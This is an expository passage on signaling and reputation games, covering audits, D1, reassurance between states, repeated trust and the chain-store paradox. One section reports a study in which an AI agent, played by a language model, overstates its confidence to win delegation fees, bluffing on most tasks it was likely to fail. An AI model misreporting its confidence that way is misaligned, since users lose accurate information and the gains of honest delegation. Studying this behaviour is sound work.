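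The user gains nothing from the audit in the semi-separating equilibrium. At p = 0.2, the user gains an average of 0.48 per encounter from trusting benign parties and loses the same amount to betrayals. The whole benefit goes to benign parties, who earn 4 each on average instead of nothing. If the audit is made harder for malicious parties, so that it lowers their payoff by 9, the user trusts audited parties more often, 90% of the time, but malicious parties copy the audit as often as before and the user still gains nothing. Once it lowers their payoff by more than 10, they stop copying it, and the user's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.8.

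A binding promise would help the user here, as it does with checking. If the user committed to trusting slightly fewer than 60% of audited parties, no malicious party would take the audit, and the user would earn almost 0.48 per encounter. The promise has to be binding because, once only benign parties took the audit, the user would be tempted to trust all of them.

*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2017) models a crisis in which a weak challenger can escalate to imitate a tough one. A tough challenger would fight if resisted and a weak one would back down, but the defender does not know which type it faces. The defender gives in if the probability that the challenger is tough is above 80%. When the prior probability of toughness is above that level, both types escalate and the defender gives in. When it is below, tough challengers always escalate, weak ones bluff just often enough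 to bring the posterior after escalation to 80%, and the defender resists half the time. At a prior of 50%, weak challengers bluff a quarter of the time, and a quarter of all encounters end in war. There would be no war if the defender knew the challenger's type. A tough challenger cannot prove its toughness by escalating, because weak challengers would copy any escalation that was sure to make the defender give in.

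### Beliefs about acts that never happen

The audit game has another equilibrium at p = 0.2, in which nobody takes the audit and the user declines everyone. Whether a benign party could do better by taking the audit depends on what the user would conclude from it. Bayes' rule gives no answer, because the audit has probability zero in this equilibrium and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Slantchev compares the problem to deciding what to believe if the sun rose in the west. A belief about a player who has made a move that the equilibrium rules out is called an off-path belief, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any such belief.

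Suppose the user thinks that only someone with something to hide would go to the trouble of an audit. The user then declines audited parties too, so nobody has a reason to be audited, and the user never sees evidence against the belief. A user who thinks the audit means nothing also declines, because their estimate stays at 20%, above the threshold. Slantchev's game has a similar equilibrium, in which no challenger escalates because the defender would take escalation as a sign of weakness. He describes the defender as "threatening with beliefs" and finds such a threat no more credible than a threat to act against one's own interest.

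Rasmusen's (2005) *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* shows how much can depend on beliefs about unexpected actions. In its example, 90% of potential students hate economics, 10% love it, and a university cannot tell them apart. Both sides gain 20 if the university admits a lover and lose 10 if it admits a hater, and a rejected applicant loses 1 for applying. In one equilibrium, only lovers apply and the university admits them. In the other, nobody applies because the university would reject any applicant. Rejection is reasonable if the university assumes that an application is a mistake both types are equally likely to make, since the applicant is then a hater with probability 90%, but not if the university recognises that haters lose by applying whether or not they are admitted.

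### The intuitive criterion and D1

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed the intuitive criterion, which removes equilibria of this kind by restricting off-path beliefs. After an unexpected act, the user must assign probability zero to any type that could not gain from it even if the user responded as favourably as possible, provided that some other type could gain.

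If the audit itself lowers a malicious party's payoff by 12, the equilibrium without audits fails the criterion. A malicious party would lose 2 overall even if the user were certain to trust it afterwards, while a benign party could gain 8. The user must therefore conclude that anyone who takes the audit is benign, so benign parties will take it. If the audit lowers a malicious party's payoff by 6, the equilibrium passes. A malicious party could gain 4 overall if the user trusted it, so the criterion does not rule out a malicious party taking the audit, and the user may remain as suspicious as before.

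The D1 test, which Cho and Kreps also introduced, compares the user responses that would make each type gain from the audit. A benign party would gain if the user then trusted it with a probability above 20%, and a malicious party only if that probability were above 60%. Every response that benefits the malicious type therefore benefits the benign type too, but some benefit only the benign type. D1 then requires the user to attribute the audit entirely to the benign type. The user would trust an audited party, so benign parties would take the audit, and the equilibrium without audits fails in this case too. The semi-separating equilibrium passes both tests because some parties take the audit and others skip it, so Bayes' rule determines the user's beliefs after either choice.

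*Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) gives a deeper reason for D1. It studies games in which all types rank the user's responses in the same order, as they do whenever the user has two responses and every type prefers the same one. In almost all finite games of this kind, D1 keeps exactly the strategically stable outcomes, which are roughly those that survive every possible pattern of small mistakes. The equilibrium without audits survives only some patterns. At p = 0.2, it breaks down if benign parties take the audit by accident more than 2.25 times as often as malicious ones, because the probability that an audited party is malicious is then below 10%.

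D1 favours the benign type here only because both types value trust equally. Suppose trust is worth 40 to a malicious party, which may be realistic if one large theft brings more than years of honest trade. With an audit cost of 6, a malicious party profits if the user trusts it with a probability above 15%, while a benign party still needs 20%. Under D1, the user now attributes an unexpected audit to the malicious type, and so is right to be suspicious of a stranger who volunteers for one. At p = 0.2, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody takes the audit.

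One of several objections to these tests concerns the belief that D1 requires. When the audit costs a malicious party 6, a user who attributed every audit to benign parties and trusted them all would attract every malicious party as well, and the belief would be wrong. Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, use a stricter standard, which requires that the types who gain from an unexpected act be exactly those to whom the user would attribute it. An audit that costs a malicious party 12 meets that standard and one that costs 6 does not. A benign party could avoid this problem by taking a longer audit. If both costs rise in proportion, an audit 1.7 times as long costs a malicious party 10.2, more than trust is worth, and costs a benign party 3.4. For a broad class of games in which the sender can adjust the signal, Eső and Schummer show that the outcome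 D1 selects is the only one that meets their standard.

Sobel objects that this outcome ignores the prior. Suppose that the user, instead of trusting or declining, pays a price that rises steadily with confidence, from 0 for a party known to be malicious to 10 for one known to be benign. The counterparty can choose the length of the audit, which costs a benign party 2 a day and a malicious one 6. If 1% of parties are malicious and nobody takes an audit, every party receives 9.9. This equilibrium fails both tests, because a benign party can stand out by taking a very short audit that a malicious party would lose money by copying. In the only outcome that passes, benign parties take an audit of 1.67 days, just long enough that a malicious party gains nothing by copying them, and keep 6.67. They still keep 6.67 if only one party in a million is malicious, although without audits each party would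 receive almost 10. If there are no malicious parties, nobody takes an audit.

Sobel thinks pooling may be more plausible when malicious parties are very rare. He notes that some theorists have proposed tests that select pooling, but that some games may have no equilibrium that passes them. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes another test, stricter than the intuitive criterion, that avoids separating equilibria "when they do not make sense". The objection is weaker in the original audit game, where the user either trusts or declines. When the prior is below 0.1, an equilibrium in which the user trusts everyone without an audit passes both tests, because benign parties already get their best possible outcome.

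All of these tests treat an unexpected act as a deliberate choice by someone who understands the equilibrium. Rasmusen points out that one could instead argue that anyone foolish enough to apply to a university that rejects everyone cannot love economics. To avoid this problem, he suggests assuming that a few lovers of economics enjoy writing applications. Some people then always apply, so Bayes' rule always applies and the university learns that applicants are worth admitting. Similarly, if a few benign parties took audits for reasons of their own, users would not have to guess what an audit meant.

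### Reassurance between states

States that want peace may arm against each other because each fears that the other is hostile. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how such states could use costly signals to reassure each other. His central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

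Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version with two rounds. In each round both states choose at once whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own type, and each assigns the same probability t to the other being benign, which corresponds to 1 − p. The second-round payoffs are:

| Type | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect | Only this state cooperates |
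|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a weight α, which measures how much is at stake. In the second round, a hostile state always defects, and a benign state cooperates if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be benign.

The first round serves the same purpose as the audit. Both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit a benign one. Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not. Cooperating rather than defecting then lowers a hostile state's expected payoff by α and a benign state's by α × (1 − 2t). In the second round, the other side's trust raises either type's payoff by 2t. As in the audit game, the signal separates the types if the loss from cooperating is larger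 than the gain from trust for a hostile state and smaller for a benign one. When t is below one half, the first-round stakes α must therefore lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

If the stakes are lower, hostile states sometimes cooperate in the first round to exploit the other side in the second. If they are higher, benign states are afraid to cooperate and everyone defects. When t is above one half and the stakes are low, all states cooperate in the first round, so a benign state learns nothing about the other side's type before a hostile one defects in the second. The 2025 paper *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, which builds on Kydd's work, finds similar behaviour in a model of recurring conflict. Over a middle range of costs, bad types imitate good ones just enough to keep the other side indifferent.

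Kydd was answering offensive realists, political scientists who argue that if a signal is safe enough for a frightened benign state to send, it is also safe enough for a hostile state to copy. Yoder and Haynes quote his conclusion that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". With the payoffs above, there is a suitable range of stakes at every positive level of trust, but it becomes very narrow as trust falls. At t = 20%, the first-round stakes must be between 40% and 67% of the second-round ones. At t = 10% the range is 20% to 25%, and at t = 1% it is 2% to 2.04%. Governments that distrust each other that much would have to know their level of distrust very precisely to choose the right stakes.

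Yoder and Haynes also mention an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds at any level of trust, much like the one in which nobody takes the audit. Like Kydd, they set it aside as unrealistic when the states have a better option.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that existing models make reassurance look easier than it is. He stresses that a credible signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. But the signals available to a peaceful state usually make it more vulnerable, so even honest senders hesitate. A state that is growing stronger is a further problem because it may cooperate only until it has the power to stop. In the terms of the audit game, a rising hostile state values trust more than a benign one does, so a cost that would deter an ordinary impostor may not deter it. It is also often unclear which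 issue a friendly act concerns. A hostile state can concede something it cares little about and present this as evidence of its general intentions.

### Helpful software and attackers

A malicious party often has to give up some of the harm it could do in order to look benign. *Analyzing Defense Strategies Against Mobile Information Leakages* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2019) describes apps that request data from phone sensors, such as the accelerometer, that they can read without the owner's permission. A malicious app can use this data to infer private information. It can make the same modest requests as an honest app, but then it gets less data. Honest apps also sometimes make large requests, because more data can improve their performance. A defence program that allows or blocks each request therefore cannot treat a large request as proof of malice or a modest one as proof of honesty.

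*Ambiguous Data Injection Impacting Age of Incorrect Information* (Badia, Bonagura and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller that monitors a physical system, such as a power grid, with help from an outside node that may be benign or malicious. As the system changes, the controller's information becomes wrong at a rate called the drift, and each report from the controller's own sensors corrects it. A benign node sends additional correct reports, while a malicious one sends false reports to keep the controller misinformed for longer. Both sides pay for the reports they send, and both know the prior probability that the node is malicious. The game has a single Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

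Badia and colleagues find that benign and malicious nodes usually respond in the same way to a change in conditions. When the controller's reporting cost rises, it sends fewer reports and both types of node become more active, the benign to fill the gap and the malicious to exploit it. When the node's own reporting cost rises, both types send fewer reports, so raising that cost to deter attacks also discourages benign nodes from helping. A higher prior probability that the node is benign also makes both types more active, because the controller is less cautious. A malicious node is then rarer but does much more damage, even though the controller has better information on average.

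Drift separates the types. As the system changes faster, there are more errors to correct, so a benign node sends more reports. A malicious node sends fewer, because the system is already producing errors without its help. In the model's equations, an attacker that pays K per report does best to send false reports at the rate

1/√K − d − u

where d is the drift and u is the rate of the controller's own reports, or to send none if the result is negative. With u held constant, each increase in drift reduces the false reports by the same amount. A controller that can vary the drift, or knows when it has changed, can watch which way the node's activity moves.

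The attacker in this model cares about current damage and the cost of its reports, but not about the controller's trust. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker might sometimes support the controller. If the controller excluded nodes that became less active as drift increased, an attacker would have a reason to send more reports at those times, like a benign node. The controller could still identify attackers by their response to drift only if they lost more by imitating benign nodes than they gained from continued access.

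## Repeated dealings: how a malicious party earns trust and when it betrays

An attacker that sends helpful reports to keep its access does less harm now for a chance to do more later. Whether this benefits the attacker depends on how many rounds remain and how much each is worth to it. With several rounds ahead, a malicious party may behave well for a long time, so the user has to judge how strongly good behaviour suggests that the party is benign.

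### Friend or enemy

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. In the version that later papers took up, the other person is an adviser who is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to decide badly. The receiver learns after each decision whether the advice was right, so a lie exposes the enemy. According to the summary in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

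This trade-off is easy to calculate in Morris's own advice game. In each round the right answer is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The receiver picks a number between them and loses the square of its distance from the right answer, so its best choice is the probability it assigns to 1. Suppose the enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. If the receiver thinks the advice is right with probability r, a lie earns the enemy r² and the truth earns (1 − r)². After a lie, the receiver ignores the enemy and picks 1/2, which earns the enemy 1/4 in each later round.

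Now let there be two rounds, the second worth S times as much as the first, and let the receiver start out 80% confident that the adviser is a friend. In the second round the enemy has no reputation left to protect and lies. In the first, lying and telling the truth are equally good for the enemy when

2r − 1 = S × ((0.8/r)² − 1/4)

The left side is the extra gain from lying now, and the right side is the resulting loss in the second round, where 0.8/r is the receiver's confidence after truthful advice.

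| Second round's stake, relative to the first | Enemy lies in round 1 | Confidence in a friend after truthful advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 23% | 84% |
| 3 | 0% | 80% |

When the later decision matters more, the enemy gives better advice early on. Good advice is then weaker evidence of friendship and raises the receiver's confidence only slowly, though a single lie still destroys it. In the last row, friends and enemies both tell the truth in round 1, so the receiver learns nothing about the adviser.

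As long as an enemy gives truthful advice, it is as useful as a friend's. Sobel thought the theory justified long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because the hope of later gains can keep even a hostile party useful for a time. David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel have since run a game of this kind in the laboratory.

### The trust game over two rounds and more

In the running example, the user gains 1 if the counterparty honours its trust and loses 9 if the counterparty betrays it. The self-interested malicious type gains 1 by honouring trust and 3 by betraying it. Suppose the two sides meet twice and a single betrayal reveals the counterparty's type, so the user declines from then on.

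In the second round the malicious type betrays, so the user trusts only if the posterior probability of malice is at most 0.1. If the prior is already below 0.1, the malicious type behaves well in the first round, because a payoff of 1 now and 3 later is better than 3 now. The user learns nothing from this good conduct, trusts again, and is betrayed in the second round as often as in a single deal.

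At a prior of 0.18, the user would decline a single deal. If every malicious party behaved well in the first of two rounds, the posterior would stay at 0.18, the user would decline the second deal, and good conduct would earn only the first payoff of 1. If every malicious party betrayed in the first round, good conduct would prove that a party was benign, so a malicious party would do better to behave well first and betray later. The malicious type therefore mixes, as in the semi-separating equilibrium of the audit game, and betrays in the first round just often enough that the posterior after good conduct falls to 0.1.

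Of 1,000 counterparties at this prior, 820 are benign and 180 malicious. About 89 of the malicious ones betray in the first round and 91 behave well, so one in ten of the 911 who behaved well is malicious. The probability of betrayal in the first round is 8.9%, below the trust threshold, so the user engages and expects to gain 0.11. In the second round the user is indifferent and trusts with probability 2/3. This makes the malicious type indifferent between betraying in the first round, which earns 3, and waiting, which earns 1 + (2/3) × 3 = 3.

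The user can engage as long as the probability of betrayal in the first round is at most 0.10. Good conduct must raise the probability that the party is benign from 1 − p to 0.9, where p is the prior probability that it is malicious. By Bayes' rule, the party therefore behaves well in the first round with probability (1 − p)/0.9. This is at least 0.9 when 1 − p is at least 0.81, so the highest acceptable p is 0.19, or 1 − 0.9², compared with 0.10 in a single round.

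Each additional round multiplies the required probability of a benign party by 0.9:

| Equal rounds | Lowest acceptable probability that the party is benign | Highest acceptable prior of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 88% |

The same powers appear in the chain-store game, in which an incumbent firm fights early rivals to scare off later ones.

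The malicious type's timing follows from the table. At a prior of 18% with five rounds, it always behaves well for the first three, because the user would still trust it with only two rounds left. It mixes in the fourth round and betrays in the fifth if the user still trusts it. At a prior of 40%, it has to mix from the first round, and each round of good conduct then lowers the posterior, from 40% to 34%, 27%, 19% and 10%.

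A user who engages at 40% gains only about 0.15 over all five rounds. The user's doubts also hurt the benign party. After the first round, the user trusts with probability 2/3 each time, and once the user declines, too few rounds remain to start again. Even a benign party that behaves perfectly has only a 20% chance of being trusted in all five rounds.

### When the last deal is the largest

Suppose the second of two deals is ten times the size of the first for both sides. The trust threshold remains 0.1, because the user's possible gain and loss have grown by the same factor. At a prior of 18%, the malicious type still betrays in the first round about half the time. But it would now earn 30 from betraying in the second round, so the user has to trust it in that round with probability 1/15 instead of 2/3. Otherwise the malicious type would never betray early. If the prior is below 10%, the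 malicious type waits until the second round to betray, and the user loses 90 instead of 9.

The loss from the last deal may also grow faster than the gain. If the user stands to gain 10 and lose 990, the threshold for that deal is 1%, so a user with a prior of 5% would refuse it on its own. If a small deal comes first, the malicious type must bring the posterior down to 1% before the large one, so it betrays in the first round 81% of the time, when the user loses only 9. The user accepts this sequence up to a prior of 10.9%, because the probability that the counterparty is benign must be at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The user still rarely trusts in the large deal, so most of the benefit comes from the small one.

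A type with opposed preferences loses 1 each time it behaves well. If two deals are equal in size, behaving well in the first and betraying in the second gives it −1 + 9 = 8, less than the 9 it gets by betraying at once. It waits only if the second deal is more than 10/9 times the size of the first. A swindler therefore has more reason than an enemy to behave well for a long time, unless the enemy expects a larger deal later.

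### Starting small

If a betrayal in a small deal does little harm, the user may want malicious parties to betray early. A project summarized on Grantome, a database of research grants, studies this idea with arms reduction as its example. Countries usually agree on a few issues first and add more in phases, because under one huge agreement, a country that kept its side would face disaster if the other cheated.

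Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied a long partnership in which each side is unsure of the other's type. The partners set the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) finds that in the best equilibria of such a partnership, the stakes generally start small and grow, the types separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

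In the running example, a self-interested malicious party that betrays now gets 3 times the current stake. If it waits a round, it gets the current stake plus 3d times the next one, where d is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It betrays now if the next stake is less than 2/(3d) times the current one. A very impatient party, with d = 0.5, betrays at once even if the stakes grow by almost a third each round. With d = 0.9, it waits unless the stakes shrink by more than about a quarter. A user who steadily raises the stakes to test such a party therefore gives it a reason to behave well during the test and betray later.

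Starting small works better against a type with opposed preferences, because that type loses in every round in which it behaves well. The stakes can grow by a factor of up to 10/(9d) a round, or 23% at d = 0.9, and it will still betray immediately. Suppose 90% of potential partners are of this type. In the first round the user expects to lose 8 times the first stake. The user then gains from the benign 10% as the stakes grow, and if the user discounts the future at the same rate, these gains cover the loss after 21 more rounds.

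However, the user must be able to stick to the schedule. After one honest round in this example, the user knows that the partner is benign, and both would like to move straight to full stakes. A malicious party that expects this will behave well for one round and wait for full stakes. An inspector who promises random checks has a similar problem, because he later has no reason to carry them out. Watson's first paper imposes a strong condition that rules out plans the partners would want to renegotiate. Exactly one equilibrium satisfies it, and that equilibrium still starts small, but the quick separation in the second paper depends on the partners holding to their plan.

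A target who watches for early exploitation may see none if the enemy is patient. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) analyse a known adversary who may have a secret source of intelligence. An adversary who has one leaves the information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target grows careless and acts more openly on its own information. When the stakes are small, the adversary has little reason to reveal the source by using it.

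Early separation is also undesirable in some relationships. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who is honest about its aims and a receiver who may be biased, such as a manufacturer recommending prices to a retailer with other interests. An unbiased receiver does what the adviser would want, while a biased one would like to shift each decision by b, on a scale where the two possible states are 1 apart. Doing so reveals the bias and ends the useful advice.

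By behaving well for one more round, the biased receiver gives up b² times the current stake and gets good information for another round, which is worth a quarter of the next stake. It is indifferent between behaving well and betraying when each stake is 4b² times the one before, so the stakes quadruple every round if b is 1. With a larger bias, the stakes start smaller and grow faster. The receiver mixes so that its reputation improves fast enough to support truthful advice later without making the adviser stop telling the truth now. If it betrayed more often, the adviser would stop telling the truth now, and if it betrayed less often, its reputation would later be too weak.

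The adviser in this model doesn't want to expose the biased receiver at the start, because it would rather communicate with a biased receiver than not communicate at all. In the trust game, dealing with a malicious party has value only until the betrayal. Whether a user should try to provoke an early betrayal therefore depends on how useful the malicious party is in the meantime.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

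In the models so far, one betrayal is enough to expose a malicious party. But in financial markets, an honest tip can also turn out to be wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is imperfect. They found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

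Suppose an honest insider's tips are right 70% of the time, and a manipulator always announces the opposite of what its private information suggests, so its tips are right 30% of the time. A wrong tip is 7/3 times as likely from a manipulator as from an honest insider. If the prior probability that the insider is a manipulator is 10%, one wrong tip raises it to 21%, and a right tip after that brings it back to 10%. If the insiders' information were right 95% of the time, one wrong tip would raise the probability to 68%, and if the information were always right, a wrong tip would prove that the insider is a manipulator. A real manipulator leaves even weaker evidence, because it sometimes tells the truth to repair its reputation.

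Benabou and Laroque concluded that where the public cannot easily verify honesty, regulators may have to restrict trading by insiders. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* drops their assumption that some insiders are honest and studies small traders, who can move prices only by announcing their trades. If a trader cares little about future profits, the market ignores the announcements. A trader who cares more may announce trades truthfully when informed, but may also bluff when uninformed, buying at random, announcing the purchase and selling after the price rises. Traders who are less likely to have inside information bluff more.

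Gelsomini also examines an American rule that makes company officers and directors give up profits from trades they reverse within six months. The rule stops the bluffing, but if the private information stays secret for long enough, the rule also prevents reversals that would bring prices closer to the true value.

*The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) shows people using the same loophole in a repeated laboratory game, where the other side could later detect some lies but not others. When participants could build reputations, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of honesty if the user could never have recognised the lies.

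### Advisers who dislike lying

Malice may also be a matter of degree. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) models senders whose psychological cost of lying is private and fixed over time. For example, an estate agent wants every client to buy, but only some houses are good value. Each client deals with the agent once, after seeing how earlier recommendations turned out. Suppose the client's benefit from a good house equals the loss from a bad one, and the agent gains 1 from each sale. Let c be the agent's cost of recommending a bad house.

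If 30% of houses are good and the agent is honest, clients buy 30% of the time. An agent who could commit to a policy would do better by recommending all the good houses and three sevenths of the bad ones. Half the recommended houses would then be good, so clients would be just willing to buy but would gain nothing on average. Sales would double to 60%, and with a lying cost of 0.2, the agent would earn 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 per client.

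If everyone knows the agent's lying cost, the agent cannot reach this figure, however patient it is. To keep clients willing to buy, it must sometimes admit that a house is bad. Because it is willing to admit this sometimes, admitting it every time must earn just as much, and that policy earns at most 0.3.

When clients are uncertain about the lying cost, most agents do better, because an agent with a low cost can imitate one with a higher cost, whom clients trust more. Pei shows that for a very patient agent, the highest equilibrium payoff depends on the agent's own cost and on the highest cost that clients think possible. The probability of the highest-cost type affects only how long it takes to build the reputation, which hardly matters to a patient agent. As the highest cost approaches the value of a sale, every type can get close to what it would earn by committing to a policy. The limit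 of trust here depends on which types the prior includes, whereas in the trust game with a fixed number of rounds it depends on the user's prior probabilities.

The possibility of very honest agents can also hurt dishonest ones. Suppose some agents find lying so painful that they never lie, and agents can communicate only by recommending houses. Other ethical agents, whose lying cost exceeds the value of a sale, can then secure the payoff of full honesty by copying them. No equilibrium can give these agents less, so dishonest agents cannot hide occasional lies among theirs. If agents can also send a message with no direct consequences, they can credibly declare at the start whether they are ethical. A dishonest agent has no reason to claim to be ethical, because it would then have to recommend honestly, for a payoff of 0.3. Pei offers the main result as a proof of concept, since it covers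 only a special class of games.

### Delegating to an AI agent of uncertain honesty

An AI agent that earns a fee for each task has a similar reason to exaggerate its chances of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task reliably at some effort or pay the agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, and a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees over time. The user is unsure of the agent's honesty and its ability, meaning how often it finds tasks easy, and must delegate a task to learn whether the agent succeeds at it.

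The user should delegate if the probability of success exceeds 1 − (e − f)/v, where e is the effort of doing the task themselves, f the fee and v the value of success. If v = 10, e = 5 and f = 1, the threshold is 60%. If the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, the user would delegate only the easy ones, provided they could rely on the agent to identify them.

In the last round, a strategic agent reports high confidence on everything if the user acts on the reports. High reports then come from all easy tasks and from the strategic agents' hard ones. Let θ be the share of tasks that the user expects to be easy and h the probability that the agent is honest. The odds that a high report refers to an easy task are

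θ / ((1 − h) × (1 − θ))

and the user follows high reports if these odds are at least (60 − 20)/(90 − 60), or 4/3. Arghal and colleagues call this conditional trust. Below that level, the user delegates nothing, whatever the agent reports, and even an honest agent's high confidence is useless.

Above it, there may also be an equilibrium with blind trust, in which the user delegates after either report. The average task must be worth delegating, and strategic agents must be numerous enough to make low reports meaningless. These are the regions for the example:

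| Tasks the user expects to be easy | Conditional trust | Blind trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | if at least 68% of agents are honest | never |
| 50% | if at least 25% are honest | never |
| 60% | at any level of honesty | if at most 53% are honest |
| 80% | at any level of honesty | if at most 75% are honest |

So a counterparty's ability, rather than its honesty, can be the reason to delegate to it. If most counterparties are honest, blind trust cannot occur in the third row, because a low report is usually a real warning.

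With two rounds, a strategic agent must weigh the fee now against the user's trust later. Honest reporting by every agent is never an equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be honest, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could bluff without risking its reputation.

If the user would go on trusting the agent after a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust and the agent cares enough about the next fee, it bluffs only some of the time, at a rate that leaves the user indifferent between trusting it again and not after a failure. As in the two-round trust game, greater patience changes how often the user forgives, but not how often the agent misbehaves.

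The agent can also conceal that a task is easy by giving a low report. This benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which requires strategic agents to outnumber honest ones.

Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model in the agent's role and told it the true probability of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. When the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time. The payoffs it predicted show that it held back because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate, and because it behaved as though a single failure could ruin its reputation even when the reputation was safe.

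On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked it and by 19 points when it played the game. Among answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, accuracy fell from 87% to 74% in the game.

A user who took the first experiment's reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that a perfectly honest agent would have brought. Knowing how the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs. If every agent is strategic, a user who trusts the reports does better without any agent unless at least 64% of agents are of the more able type. Even if all agents are of that type, the user loses 36% of the possible gains.

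## Long relationships: why a small probability of an unusual type matters

In the repeated trust game, a malicious party behaves well for a while to pass for a benign one, and the user's prior determines how long this can last. In a very long relationship, even an extremely rare type can determine what everyone does. Game theorists discovered this while trying to explain why a large firm would start a price war that loses it money.

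### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a chain store with a monopoly in a series of towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market, or it can fight by cutting prices until both lose money. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use the following payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1:

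| Outcome in one town | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival enters, chain shares | b | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Selten showed that if all players are fully rational, the chain will not fight the first few rivals to deter the rest, although that seems the obvious strategy. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival enters. In the town before that, a fight could not change what happens in the last one, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and earns nothing, even if there are 1,000 towns.

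Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what rival 101 should do if the chain has fought the first 100. Selten's reasoning implies that it should enter and expect the chain to share, even though that prediction has failed 100 times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the problem to the assumption that the chain's preference for sharing is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under this assumption, rivals are so certain of the preference that nothing the chain does can change their minds.

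### A small chance of a tough chain

Kreps and Wilson removed this certainty. In their model, rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain is tough, meaning it loses 1 by sharing and nothing by fighting. An ordinary chain, which they call weak, has the payoffs in the table. To a rival, the tough chain is the malicious type, because it would rather fight than share even when no other rival will see the fight.

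In the last town, a rival that enters gains b if the chain is weak and loses 1 − b if it is tough, so the rival stays out if p is above b. With n rivals still to decide, the threshold falls to bⁿ, much as each extra round in the trust game multiplied the required probability of a benign party by 0.9.

A tough chain always fights, and a weak one shares in the last town. In earlier towns, a weak chain is certain to fight if p, the probability that it is tough, is at least bⁿ⁻¹, because the next rival will then stay out. If p is lower, the weak chain fights with exactly the probability that makes a fight raise p to bⁿ⁻¹. The next rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a. If the chain ever shares, all later rivals conclude that it is weak and enter. If a rival stays out, nobody learns anything about the chain, so p does not change.

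Kreps and Wilson trace the game for p = 1/10 and b = 1/2:

| Rivals left | Probability that the chain is tough | Rival | Weak chain, if the rival enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Stays out | Always fights |
| 4 | 10% | Stays out | Fights 78% of the time |
| 3 | 10% | Enters | Fights 33% of the time |
| 2, after one fight | 25% | Indifferent | Fights 33% of the time |
| 1, after two fights | 50% | Indifferent | Shares |

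With 100 towns, no rival enters until the 98th, so a weak chain earns 97a on average without having to fight for it. If rivals were sure it was weak, it would earn nothing.

This pattern holds even if the tough type is much rarer. With b = 1/2 and a prior of one in a thousand, only the last nine rivals might enter. With a prior of one in a million, only the last nineteen might. If the prior is exactly zero, all of them enter. In a long game, raising the prior from zero to one in a million therefore matters far more than raising it from one in a million to one in ten.

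A weak chain may also never be exposed, as Rasmusen points out in *Kreps and Wilson Chainstore Paradox Article, JET 1982; The Intuitive Criterion* (2004). If it happens to fight each time a rival enters, the last rival may be too afraid to enter. In the example, with a = 2, this happens in 1 in 36 of the games in which the chain is weak.

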